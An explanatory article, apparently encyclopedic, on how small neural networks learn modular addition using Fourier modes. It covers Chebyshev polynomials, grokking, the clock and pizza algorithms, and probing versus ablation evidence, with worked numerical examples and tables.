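# Fourier and Chebyshev structure in neural networks that learn periodic and harmonic tasks

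## Periodic tasks, Fourier modes and Chebyshev polynomials

A periodic task is one whose inputs or answers wrap around. For example, the month after December is January, and the last digit of a counter returns to 0 after 9. Neural networks that learn such tasks often learn to represent their inputs with sine and cosine waves, even when their design includes no waves. Researchers have worked this out in most detail for very small networks that do arithmetic, and they have found similar waves in how large language models represent numbers and months. Two older mathematical tools describe these findings. Fourier analysis breaks a function into waves of different frequencies. Chebyshev polynomials, which Pafnuty Chebyshev introduced in the 1850s, show how to build a fast cosine wave from a slow one using only multiplication and addition.

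### Modular addition and the networks that learn it

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p, the modulus. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a clock, where the modulus is 12. Five hours after 8 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 8 + 5 = 13, which leaves a remainder of 1. With a modulus of 113, 100 + 20 gives 7.

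Pearce and colleagues liken the networks that learn this task to fruit flies in neuroscience. Their main attraction is their small size. A modulus of 113 allows only 113 × 113 = 12,769 questions, so a researcher can test a network on all of them and then inspect every weight. This makes complete explanations a realistic aim. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), for instance, traces two-layer networks from the dynamics of training to the finished algorithm.

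*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a network that has become a common reference point. The network is a transformer, the type behind today's language models, with a single layer. Its input is three tokens: the number a, the number b and an equals sign.

1. Each number enters as a one-hot vector, a list of 113 entries that are all 0 except for a single 1 at the position of that number.
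2. A matrix turns the one-hot vector into an embedding, the list of 128 numbers by which the network represents that token.
3. Four attention heads carry information from the positions of a and b to the position of the equals sign, in proportions that depend on the tokens.
4. Each of 512 hidden neurons computes a weighted sum of the numbers at that position. It passes the sum on if it is positive and passes on 0 otherwise, a rule that goes by the name of ReLU.
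5. Further matrices turn the neurons' outputs into 113 logits, one score for each possible answer. The highest score wins.

Training adjusts all these matrices in small steps so that the right answer scores higher on a set of examples. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the pairs, roughly 3,800 of them, and kept the rest for testing. They also used weight decay, which steadily pulls every weight towards zero. Pearce and colleagues studied an even simpler model, with a modulus of 67, no attention and only 24 hidden neurons.

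One-hot inputs don't tell the network that the numbers have an order, or that 112 is next to 0, because the vectors for 5 and 6 are exactly as far apart as the vectors for 5 and 80. If the embeddings later form a circle, the network learned that structure during training.

### The discrete Fourier transform

A Fourier mode over the inputs 0, 1, …, p − 1 is a wave of the form

cos(2πkn/p) or sin(2πkn/p),

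where n is the input and k, the frequency, is a whole number. The wave completes k cycles over the p inputs, so its period is p/k. Over the numbers 0 to 999, for example, a wave of frequency 100 has period 10, and it takes the same value at all numbers that end in the same digit. A wave of frequency 200 has period 5. It is a harmonic of the wave of frequency 100, because its frequency is a whole multiple of 100.

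The discrete Fourier transform is the procedure that writes any list of p numbers as a sum of such modes. To find out how much of frequency k a list x_0, …, x_{p−1} contains, multiply the list entry by entry with the cosine of that frequency and add up the products, then do the same with the sine:

A_k = Σ x_n cos(2πkn/p),  B_k = Σ x_n sin(2πkn/p).

The power at frequency k is A_k² + B_k². When the list rises and falls in step with the wave, the products of their values add up to a large total, but otherwise positive and negative products cancel.

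The pattern +1, −1, +1, −1, … over the ten numbers 0 to 9 repeats every two steps, so it completes five cycles in ten steps and should have frequency 5. At k = 5 the cosine is cos(πn), which is the same pattern, so all ten products equal 1 and A_5 = 10. The sine of that frequency is zero at every whole number, so B_5 = 0. At k = 1 the products with the cosine are 1, −0.81, 0.31, 0.31 and −0.81, followed by the same five values again, and they sum to zero. All the other frequencies also give zero. A plot of power against frequency therefore has one peak, at 5, which corresponds to a wave that only separates even numbers from odd ones.

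Frequencies above p/2 are redundant, because on whole numbers a cosine of frequency p − k has the same values as a cosine of frequency k, and the sines differ only in sign. For p = 113, that leaves a constant plus a cosine and a sine at each of 56 frequencies. This gives 113 modes for a list of 113 numbers, so an inverse transform recovers the list exactly.

Researchers take the values of one embedding coordinate across all 113 inputs, apply the Fourier transform to that list, and repeat this for every coordinate. Then they add up the power at each frequency over all the coordinates. A peak in the result is a Fourier spike. A table of random numbers would have its power spread fairly evenly over the frequencies, so a handful of tall spikes is a sign of structure.

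### Why an input needs both a cosine and a sine

A single wave cannot give every input a different value. On a twelve-hour clock, the cosine of frequency 1 is 0.87 at both 1 o'clock and 11 o'clock, because a cosine passes through the same values rising and falling. The sine distinguishes these two hours, since it is 0.5 at 1 o'clock and −0.5 at 11 o'clock. With the cosine as one coordinate and the sine as the other, the twelve hours are equally spaced around a circle.

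Addition on that circle is rotation. Adding 5 hours means turning by 150 degrees, whatever the starting point. The wrap-around takes care of itself, since 13 hours are a turn of 390 degrees, which ends in the same place as a turn of 30 degrees. The school formula for this is

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β,

with a companion for the sine, and it calls for both coordinates of both inputs. Nanda and colleagues found that their transformer relies on identities of just this type.

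At a higher frequency, the inputs go round the circle several times. At frequency 5, each hour on the clock still has its own point, but the hours are in a different order. At frequency 3, four hours make a full turn, so 12, 4 and 8 o'clock land on the same point, and only the hour's remainder after division by 4 can be determined from that point. With a prime modulus such as 113, every frequency from 1 to 112 gives each input its own point.

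### Chebyshev polynomials

Suppose that a computation has the cosine of an angle available and needs the cosine of three times that angle. It need not recover the angle first. The Chebyshev polynomial T_n is the polynomial of degree n that makes the conversion directly:

T_n(cos θ) = cos(nθ).

T_0(x) is 1 and T_1(x) is x. After that come T_2(x) = 2x² − 1 and T_3(x) = 4x³ − 3x. An angle of 60 degrees gives a quick check. Its cosine is 0.5, and T_3(0.5) = 4 × 0.125 − 3 × 0.5 = −1, which is indeed the cosine of 180 degrees. (The letter T comes from French spellings such as "Tchebischeff".)

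That cos(nθ) should be a polynomial in cos θ at all is not obvious, as Lloyd Trefethen remarks in the textbook *Approximation Theory and Approximation Practice*. The proof takes one identity,

cos((n+1)θ) + cos((n−1)θ) = 2 cos θ cos(nθ).

Write x for cos θ, rearrange, and the result is the recurrence

T_{n+1}(x) = 2xT_n(x) − T_{n−1}(x).

Each polynomial is 2x times the previous one, minus the one before that. Starting from T_1 and T_2, this gives T_3 = 2x(2x² − 1) − x = 4x³ − 3x. On the interval from −1 to 1, T_n oscillates between −1 and 1 and reaches those bounds n + 1 times. Outside the interval it grows rapidly in magnitude; for example, T_3(2) = 26. T_n therefore behaves like a wave only on that interval, unlike a cosine, which keeps repeating however large the angle grows.

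The definition also turns one kind of series into another. A sum of cosines in the angle,

a_0 + a_1 cos θ + a_2 cos 2θ + a_3 cos 3θ + …,

is the same function as a_0 + a_1x + a_2T_2(x) + a_3T_3(x) + … with x = cos θ, and the coefficients do not change. A Fourier series in the angle is thus a Chebyshev series in its cosine. Trefethen attaches a condition, which is that the function must take the same value at θ and at −θ, so that its Fourier series has no sine terms.

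That condition is an obstacle for modular addition. No polynomial in cos θ equals sin θ, and no function of the cosine alone can distinguish 1 o'clock from 11 o'clock. A network that adds by rotation uses both cosine and sine, so Chebyshev polynomials in a single cosine cannot fully describe it.

Every polynomial can be written as a Chebyshev series. Trefethen's example is x⁵, which equals T_5(x)/16 + 5T_3(x)/16 + 5T_1(x)/8. A close fit between a network's output and a Chebyshev series is therefore weak evidence of how the network computes that output. Showing that it had learned Chebyshev polynomials as such would require finding the polynomials themselves, or their recurrence, among its internal quantities.

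### Grokking

Interest in Fourier modes in neural networks grew out of grokking, an unusual pattern of training in which a network first memorises its training examples and only long afterwards, sometimes quite suddenly, begins to answer unseen ones correctly. Ordinarily, a network improves on both at roughly the same time.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2021), at OpenAI, first reported the effect in *Grokking*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR. The better-known version, Power and colleagues (2022), followed in January 2022. They trained small two-layer transformers to fill in the gaps in tables of operations, with each number or other object represented as an unrelated symbol. Their main example is division modulo 97, with half of all the pairs in the training set. The network answered its training examples almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps. On unseen pairs it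 barely improved before step 100,000, and it took close to a million steps to catch up. They left out weight decay in that run to make the delay more visible. In a comparison on another task, combining permutations of five objects, weight decay more than halved the number of training examples the network needed relative to most of the alternatives.

Power and colleagues also published the first picture of the circles. When they reduced the output weights of a modular-addition network to two dimensions, the numbers lay along a closed loop, and each step along it added 8. The loop was clearer in networks trained with weight decay. They did not work out what the network did with the loop. Nanda and colleagues took up that question. In their runs with modulus 113, accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% after around 10,000 passes over the training data.

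Grokking and Fourier structure came to light together, but each can occur without the other. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced grokking on image, language and molecule tasks, which involve no modulus, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. Pearce and colleagues found that stronger weight decay can make a network generalise straight away. They also show a small network, trained without weight decay, that begins to generalise but then returns to memorising, which it does with periodic embeddings.

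### Present, readable, used

A network can have periodic embeddings and still have only memorised its examples, so the claim that a network "has a Fourier representation" needs careful evidence. It can mean that a periodic pattern is present in the network's weights or activations, that an observer can read some quantity, such as the last digit, from that pattern, or that the network uses the pattern to compute its answers. Each of these is harder to establish than the one before, and each needs its own test.

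A visible spike in a Fourier transform is enough to show that periodic structure is present, and such spikes are very common. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in how every language system they tested represents the numbers 0 to 999, including old word embeddings. The same spikes appear in counts of how often each number occurs in the training text. People presumably write round numbers more often than others, and an embedding can reflect that pattern even if the model has not learned any arithmetic.

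A linear probe tests whether the information is readable. It is a linear classifier or regression, trained separately from the network, that predicts a quantity from the network's activations (the numbers it computes along the way). Fu and colleagues trained probes to predict the remainder of n after division by 2, 5 or 10 from the embedding of n. They compared two networks of about 300 million parameters trained on the same text: a transformer and an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the transformer's probes scored 96 for remainders modulo 2 and 85 for remainders modulo 10. The LSTM's probes did no better than guessing, although its embeddings had more power at period 10 and its harmonics than the transformer's. The LSTM's embeddings of numbers with the same last digit vary so much that the ten groups overlap, and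 a linear classifier cannot separate them.

A probe may decode information that the network doesn't use, or miss information that it does. Linguistic probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of the information present in activations (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*), but drawing conclusions from that presence still requires care. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on image models that count objects. The researchers copied activations from one input's run into another's and checked whether the answer changed. In the middle layers, these swaps changed the answer even though probes recovered little of the count. In the final layer, probes read the count from the object positions with high accuracy, but swapping those activations no longer affected the answer.

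Even when the network does use a quantity, the probe may point in the wrong direction. In a toy transformer studied in *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), ordinary least-squares probes decoded the target, but interventions along the directions they found failed. Using every possible input as training data did not fix this. Probes with a penalty on large weights, tuned by how well such interventions worked, were largely faithful.

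Evidence that a network uses a component therefore has to come from changing the network. The simplest change is an ablation, which removes a component to see how the network's behaviour changes. To ablate Fourier modes, researchers transform the activations or weights, set the chosen frequencies to zero, transform back and run the network again. When Nanda and colleagues removed the few key frequencies that their transformer relies on, its performance fell to chance. Removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved performance.

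A good ablation also has a comparison, since deleting almost anything might do some harm. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares keeping or removing a network's strongest frequencies with doing the same to randomly drawn frequencies, using 20 draws for each network. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) makes a similar comparison for probes, outside arithmetic. It split a model's activations into many features and ranked them separately by their weight in the probe and by their influence on the model's output. Deleting features that ranked high on both flipped the output far more often than deleting the same number of features that mattered only to the probe.

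Even in the modulus-113 transformer, one of the cleanest cases in the field, a frequency can be present without being used much. The embedding contains six frequencies with noticeable strength, but the later parts of the network make significant use of only five.

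## How a trained transformer adds numbers modulo 113

The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed adds two numbers by representing them as angles. Its embedding places each number on several circles, its middle layers add the angles, and its output layer compares the sum with the angle of every possible answer. Nanda and colleagues call this the Fourier multiplication algorithm, and later papers often call it the clock.

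### The algorithm, worked with numbers

The network uses five key frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For each one, the embedding supplies the cosine and sine of w_k·a and w_k·b, where w_k = 2πk/113 is the angle of rotation at frequency k when a number increases by 1.

We can work through 100 + 20, which is 7 modulo 113, starting with frequency 14. At this frequency, adding 1 to a number turns its angle by 44.6 degrees. After removing full turns, 100 is at 140 degrees and 20 is at 172 degrees. The cosine and sine are −0.77 and 0.64 for 100, and −0.99 and 0.14 for 20.

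The attention heads and neurons then multiply these values and combine the products:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = 0.76 − 0.09 = 0.67

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb) = −0.63 − 0.11 = −0.74

These are also the cosine and sine of 7 at this frequency, because 120 is 113 steps past 7, and 113 steps make exactly 14 full turns.

The output layer has to score all 113 candidate answers. For a candidate c it computes

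cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

This looks like two more multiplications, but cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for each candidate, and the network can store them as weights. The candidate 7 scores 0.67² + 0.74², which is 1 up to rounding, and no cosine can be higher. The candidate 8 scores 0.71. The network does the same at the other four frequencies and adds up the results, so the logit of c is approximately

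Σ α_k cos(w_k(a + b − c)),

with a positive weight α_k for each key frequency.

### Where the multiplication happens

The transformer can multiply one input by another in its attention heads and ReLU neurons, but not in layers that only form weighted sums.

At the equals sign, each head outputs a weighted average of what it reads from a and what it reads from b. (The equals sign itself receives less than half a percent of the weight.) Nanda and colleagues found that the weight on a is close to ½ + g(a) − g(b), where g is a wave of a single frequency. This formula explains between 97.9% and 99.1% of the variance in the four heads' weights. If the head reads v(a) and v(b) from the two numbers, its output is

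½[v(a) + v(b)] + [g(a) − g(b)] · [v(a) − v(b)].

Multiplying out the second part gives terms such as g(a)v(b), a wave in a times a wave in b, which is the kind of product used in the addition formulas. One head produces these products at frequency 35 and another at frequency 52. The remaining two heads both have frequency 42, with opposite signs in g and almost the same v. Their products cancel and leave v(a) + v(b), which strengthens all five key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues suspect that weight decay keeps the embedding small and that the network uses two heads to compensate.

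The neurons therefore mostly compute the products at frequencies 14, 41 and 42. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* analyzes a smaller network, where it is easier to see how a ReLU neuron can multiply. This network has no attention, a modulus of 23 and 512 neurons. Each neuron adds a wave in *a* to the same wave in *b* and applies ReLU. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and the |x|/2 term behaves much like x² because it rises on both sides of zero. Squaring a sum of two cosines gives a result that includes twice their product.

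A direct test supports this reading. The researchers replaced ReLU in the trained network with other functions, without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x|, x² or x⁴. With x or x³, which have no part symmetric about zero, it fell to about 4%, the accuracy expected from guessing among 23 answers.

A single neuron also produces unwanted terms. If its input waves have phase φ (a shift along the wave), its output wave has phase 2φ. With x² as the activation, its contribution to the logit of c is proportional to

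cos²(w(a − b)/2) · [cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)].

Only the first term in the square brackets is useful. The other two depend on φ and cancel across neurons whose phases are evenly spread around the circle, as they approximately are in the trained network. The factor in front depends on the difference between the inputs, and its presence is related to a variant of the algorithm known as the pizza. Even with all 11 frequencies equally represented, this factor leaves false peaks at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 5, the false peaks at 6 and 10 are each half as high as the peak at the correct answer, 8.

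### Why one frequency is not enough

In exact arithmetic, one frequency would be enough to identify the right answer. At frequency 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score cos(2π/113), or 0.9985. The margin is only about 0.0015, so a small error anywhere in the network could give a neighbour the higher score.

Choosing a different single frequency doesn't help. Because 113 is prime, every frequency places the answers at the same 113 points on the circle in a different order, so some wrong answer always scores 0.9985. At frequency 14, that answer is 8 steps from the correct one, since 14 × 8 = 112, one short of a full circle of 113. For 100 + 20, 15 would score almost as high as the correct answer, 7.

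But different frequencies have different close rivals. At frequency 35, the answer 8 steps away scores −0.99. Adding the two waves nearly cancels that answer's score, but the answer 16 steps away remains a close rival, scoring 0.99 on one wave and 0.96 on the other. At frequency 52, that answer scores −0.65. The table below adds the key frequencies one at a time, with equal weights.

| Frequencies | Right answer's score | Best wrong answer's score | Its distance | Margin |
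|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 8 | 0.0015 |
| 14, 35 | 2 | 1.955 | 16 | 0.045 |
| 14, 35, 52 | 3 | 2.47 | 48 | 0.53 |
| 14, 35, 42, 52 | 4 | 3.01 | 48 | 0.99 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 5 | 2.59 | 16 | 2.41 |

With all five frequencies, the margin is roughly 1,500 times as large as with one. The answers adjacent to the correct one, which ranked second at frequency 1, now score −1.97. The trained network's weights are not exactly equal, so its margins differ somewhat from these.

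A network could also widen a small margin by scaling up all its logits, but that takes large weights, which weight decay penalizes. The network turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, and its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the right answer's probability. On unseen pairs, the trained transformer has a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to a probability of about 99.99998%. Reaching that loss takes a multiplier of about 7 on each cosine with the five key frequencies, but about 10,000 with a single frequency.

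How many frequencies does a larger modulus require? McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, prove a bound for m randomly chosen frequencies with equal weights and a modulus of n. The margin exceeds δm, with probability at least ρ, whenever

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For n = 113 and δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough to give a margin above 0.4 at least half the time. For a modulus of one million, twelve frequencies are enough to give a margin above 1.2 at least half the time, which is the same margin per frequency. The number of frequencies required grows with the logarithm of the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues found roughly the same growth in their trained networks. In rare cases their networks used a single frequency, but only at the edge of the range of training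 settings.

### The evidence for the circuit

An algorithm could solve the task without being the one the network runs, so Nanda and colleagues support their account with several kinds of evidence, which bear on different parts of it.

Nanda and colleagues began by looking for periodic structure, which they found throughout the network. The embedding uses six frequencies. The first attention head's weights repeat at frequency 35, and the first neuron's activations at frequency 42. They then arranged the logits in a table over all values of a and b and applied the Fourier transform along both a and b. Only 20 of the 12,769 components had significant strength, and these were the four products of sines and cosines at each of five key frequencies.

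This much regularity is unlikely to arise by chance, but it is compatible with more than one computation. Subtracting sin(wa)sin(wb) from cos(wa)cos(wb) gives cos(w(a + b)), while adding them gives cos(w(a − b)). The presence of these products therefore doesn't show which cosine the network computes.

The weights between the neurons and the logits do settle it. Together they form a matrix with 113 rows, one for each answer, and 512 columns, one for each neuron. Nanda and colleagues approximated it with just ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, and the part left over had less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm. They then measured the neurons' activity along each direction. For the cosine at frequency 14 they found

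44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb).

The coefficients are nearly equal, and the sign is the one for addition. For each of the ten directions, a single multiple of cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) explains 93.2% to 98.2% of the variance. This is better evidence than a probe could provide, because the directions come from the network's own output weights.

The logits also have the predicted form. A sum of five cosines of w_k(a + b − c), with five fitted coefficients, explains 95% of their variance. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the logits with this sum, the loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. These results show what the neurons pass to the output but not how the neurons compute it, because a layer that had memorised a table of cos(w(a + b)) would produce the same measurements.

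Nanda and colleagues fitted each neuron's activation with a degree-2 polynomial in the sines and cosines of one frequency, which combines those waves and their pairwise products. For 433 of the 512 neurons, or 84.6%, the polynomial explained more than 85% of the variance. The neurons fall into groups by frequency, and each group's output weights carry only that frequency. The 44 neurons at frequency 14, for instance, contribute almost nothing to the logits except a cosine and a sine of that frequency. This is consistent with a network that processes each frequency separately. However, the polynomials don't describe the other 79 neurons well, and a fit that explains 85% of a neuron's variance might still miss something that affects the answer.

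To test the approximations, Nanda and colleagues replaced all 433 neurons with the fitted polynomials. Accuracy did not change, and the loss rose by only 3%. In a stricter test, they kept only the parts of the neurons' activity that represent cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) at the key frequencies, and the loss fell by 77%.

The ablations were more drastic:

- Removing any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss substantially, while removing any other frequency did no harm.
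- Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸.
- Keeping only the neurons' activity along the ten output directions halved the loss.
- Keeping only the activity outside those directions raised the loss to 5.27. Giving all 113 answers equal probability would yield 4.73, so the network did worse than that.

The last result carries the most weight. The improvements of 70% or 77% sound large, but they move the right answer's probability from 99.99998% to 99.99999% and therefore mostly show that the discarded components were unnecessary. A rise from almost zero to 5.27 means that the network can no longer do the task. (Nanda and colleagues also use two of these ablations, as "restricted" and "excluded" loss, to follow training.)

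The case for the circuit depends on both the ablations and the evidence about the heads and neurons. Removing frequencies from the logits cannot reveal how the network computed those logits, since a network that had memorised the addition table would fail the same test. The heads and neurons provide evidence about the computation, but without the ablations, the periodic neurons could have been a by-product of training.

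### Other runs of the same experiment

The key frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 are specific to one training run. Nanda and colleagues repeated the experiment from four other random starting points and found different sets of three or four frequencies. One run used 40, 44 and 53, and another used 17, 32, 42 and 51. In all four runs, removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, while removing all the others reduced it to about a quarter of its original value.

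Nanda and colleagues also varied the amount of training data, the number of layers and the modulus. In nearly all the networks that they trained with weight decay and that learned the task, a few cosines explained between 84% and 99% of the variance in the logits. One outlier, trained on 80% of the pairs, had only two key frequencies, 38 and 41, which explained 64%. They count it as a variation of the same algorithm, but their description of this network is less complete because it leaves over a third of the variance unexplained.

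Networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, used between five and nine key frequencies, and their embeddings were not sparse. At the lowest dropout rate, the cosines explained only 71% to 74% of the logits' variance. These networks were also slightly less accurate, at about 99.6%. So the sum of cosines seems to be general in these experiments, but how few frequencies it uses depends on how the network is trained.

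### Multilayer perceptrons

Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, compared a one-layer transformer with two multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have layers of neurons but no attention, on addition modulo 97. The two MLPs used different activation functions. After each network had learned the task, they took the Fourier transform of its embedding and measured the share of energy in the five strongest frequencies. It was 98.5% for the transformer, and 74.7% and 75.6% for the MLPs.

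Manir and Rupa suggest that attention promotes sparsity. But their comparison can't isolate attention, because the transformer also had a different optimizer and 5,000 times as much weight decay, and they analyzed only one run of each network. The transformer's top five frequencies also include frequency 0, which is a constant, so its embedding has four strong waves. They did not remove any frequencies from these networks, so the result extends the finding that periodic structure is present but provides less evidence about how the MLPs use it.

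The two MLPs shared frequencies 6 and 21, which Manir and Rupa take as a hint of a common solution. The overlap is weak evidence, because two random sets of five drawn from the 48 possible frequencies would share at least two about one time in thirteen.

McCracken and colleagues find that a network's architecture also affects how many frequencies it uses. An MLP with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs uses every available frequency, which is about half the modulus. The modulus-23 network described above, for example, uses all 11. Adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a handful. They say they do not know why. Their bound shows only that a handful can be enough, and using every frequency would give an even larger margin.

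The sum of one wave in a and one in b, at the same frequency, fitted most first-layer neurons well in every architecture tested (MLPs and transformers with one to four layers). In MLPs, neurons in all the layers could be replaced with sums of such waves while keeping 100% accuracy on unseen pairs. Deeper transformers also needed terms in a + b from the second layer on.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads its input one token at a time and keeps a running state. In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, Rangamani (2025) trained one with a state of 256 numbers on addition modulo 113, again using 30% of the pairs. The embedding, state and output weights all concentrated on the same six frequencies: 6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54. Along the directions that the output layer reads, the final state matched combinations of cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) with a relative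 error below 2%.

Rangamani then removed frequencies from the output weights. Deleting any single one left accuracy at 99.4% or higher. Deleting them cumulatively had a much larger effect:

| Frequencies removed | Frequencies left | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | 5 | 100% |
| 47, 29 | 4 | 100% |
| 47, 29, 54 | 3 | 87.3% |
| 47, 29, 54, 6 | 2 | 28.3% |
| 47, 29, 54, 6, 15 | 1 | 6.2% |
| all six | 0 | 0.885% |

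The last figure is chance accuracy, 1 in 113. Removing one frequency was harmless here, while every such removal raised the transformer's loss, because Rangamani measured accuracy and Nanda and colleagues measured loss. Losing a frequency narrows the margin, which raises the loss at once, but accuracy falls only when the margin becomes smaller than the network's errors.

The table also supports the argument for several frequencies. With one frequency left, the network answered 6.2% of questions correctly, while a perfect version of the algorithm would answer all of them. The gap is presumably because the network's small inaccuracies are far larger than a margin of 0.0015. Rangamani found the same sparse structure, with six to eight frequencies each time, in other runs and when training on up to 70% of the pairs.

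Recurrent networks can in principle add long sequences in the same way, one number at a time. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) constructs weights that do this in a recurrent network with squaring neurons, and longer sequences do not require more neurons. The evidence that training finds such weights is still partial.

### Reuse for variables, and addition with pictures

In these experiments the model receives the numbers directly as inputs. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on addition modulo 59 in which either number could be a variable, as in "b is 17; what is b + 19?" The attention layers look up the variable's value and pass it to a final layer of neurons. That layer receives nearly the same input whether the question contains the variable or the number itself, and the inputs to its neurons closely match sums of Fourier modes.

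When Exoo and colleagues cut this last part out of the network and ran it on every pair of numbers, it answered 99.94% of them correctly. So the addition circuit works without the look-up mechanism, and the network has learned one way of adding for both kinds of question.

The setting that differs most from the original is a diffusion model, a network that generates an image by removing noise step by step. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, used pictures of the handwritten letters A to W to represent the numbers 0 to 22. The model receives two pictures and has to draw the letter for their sum. In the simplest version, each number has one fixed picture.

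The frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9 dominate this model's attention layer but do not stand out in its embedding. Where attention passes its results to the neurons, products of waves in a and b dominate. Kim and colleagues compared these products with the formulas for cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), which explained between 87% and 96% of the variance. Because an image model has no logits, they could not take the directions for this measurement from output weights, and instead estimated them from the model's activations when it was given the correct picture. This readout is less direct than the transformer's. Kim and colleagues also did not remove the frequencies to test whether the model would then get sums wrong.

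In a harder version with 256 pictures of each letter, the model needed an extra layer of neurons before attention to sort the pictures by letter. It then drew the right letter for about 94% of unseen pairs. Kim and colleagues also interrupted the drawing process and substituted a noisy picture of a wrong letter. The model could still turn it into the right letter if the swap came early, but never did if it came at step 20 of 50 or later.

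The concentration on a few frequencies broke down at around the point when the model could no longer correct the sum. Across several moduli and two sets of handwritten characters, the time of this breakdown accounted for 84% of the variance in when correction failed. The model appears to do the arithmetic first and use the remaining steps to draw the characters, but the correlation in timing does not prove that the breakdown causes correction to fail.

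## One addition algorithm or several

Two networks can represent numbers with the same waves and still combine the waves differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that some of their transformers multiplied waves, as in the clock algorithm, while others added them and then took something like an absolute value. Later researchers re-examined the same kinds of network, including two of the original trained ones, and concluded that there is only one algorithm. The disagreement is partly about measurements and partly about how much detail the description of an algorithm should include.

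### Adding waves instead of multiplying them

Both algorithms start by placing the inputs a and b on a circle at angles α = wa and β = wb, where w = 2πk/p. The clock algorithm computes cos(α + β) from products such as cos α cos β. The pizza algorithm averages the two points, which takes no multiplication.

To see where the average lies, write the two angles as m + d and m − d, so that m is halfway between them and d is half their difference. The addition formulas give

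cos(m + d) = cos m cos d − sin m sin d,
cos(m − d) = cos m cos d + sin m sin d.

In the sum of these two lines the sine products cancel, which leaves

cos α + cos β = 2 cos((α − β)/2) cos((α + β)/2).

The sines work the same way, with sin((α + β)/2) as the last factor. The average of the two points therefore lies in the direction (α + β)/2, at a distance |cos((α − β)/2)| from the centre.

That direction is half the angle the network needs. For 8 + 6 on a twelve-hour clock, the points are at 240 and 180 degrees and their average is at 210 degrees. Doubling this gives 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60, which is 2 o'clock. For 1 + 1, which also makes 2, the average is at 30 degrees, opposite the first. All pairs with the same answer have their averages on one line through the centre, and these lines divide the disc into slices, hence the name. An absolute value is the same at both ends of a line,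 and two ReLU neurons can compute one, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

To double the angle, Zhong and colleagues use the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t, which is never off by more than about 0.17. The resulting score for a candidate answer c is approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The clock algorithm's score is the second factor alone. The pizza algorithm's weakness is the first factor, which is cos 90° = 0 when the inputs are half a turn apart, so every candidate scores zero. On a clock face, for example, the pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all average to the centre, although their sums differ. With an odd modulus no two numbers are exactly opposite, but at modulus 59 the worst pairs keep less than 3% of the signal. The network therefore needs other frequencies, at which those pairs are farther from opposite.

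Zhong and colleagues prove that any weighted sum of the four embedding waves that treats a and b alike contains the factor cos((α − β)/2). They therefore identify the pizza algorithm by the pattern in its logits rather than by a particular arrangement of neurons.

### The evidence for two algorithms

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. One had standard attention. The other had fixed attention that always weighted the inputs a and b equally and could not multiply them. Both networks learned circular embeddings and solved the task.

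Gradient symmetricity, the first of the two measures, compares a logit's response to a small change in the embedding of a with its response to a small change in the embedding of b. If the network uses only the sum of the embeddings, the responses are identical and the measure is 100%. Multiplication makes the response to a depend on b, so the two responses usually differ.

The other measure, distance irrelevance, compares how much the correct answer's logit varies among input pairs with the same difference a − b to how much it varies among all pairs. A value near 0 means that the difference largely determines the logit, as the pizza formula predicts.

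| | Constant attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

With the embeddings cut down to a single circle, the constant-attention network answered 32.8% of questions correctly, and its accuracy dropped to zero at particular values of a − b. The standard network's accuracy did not depend on a − b. For each of three circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

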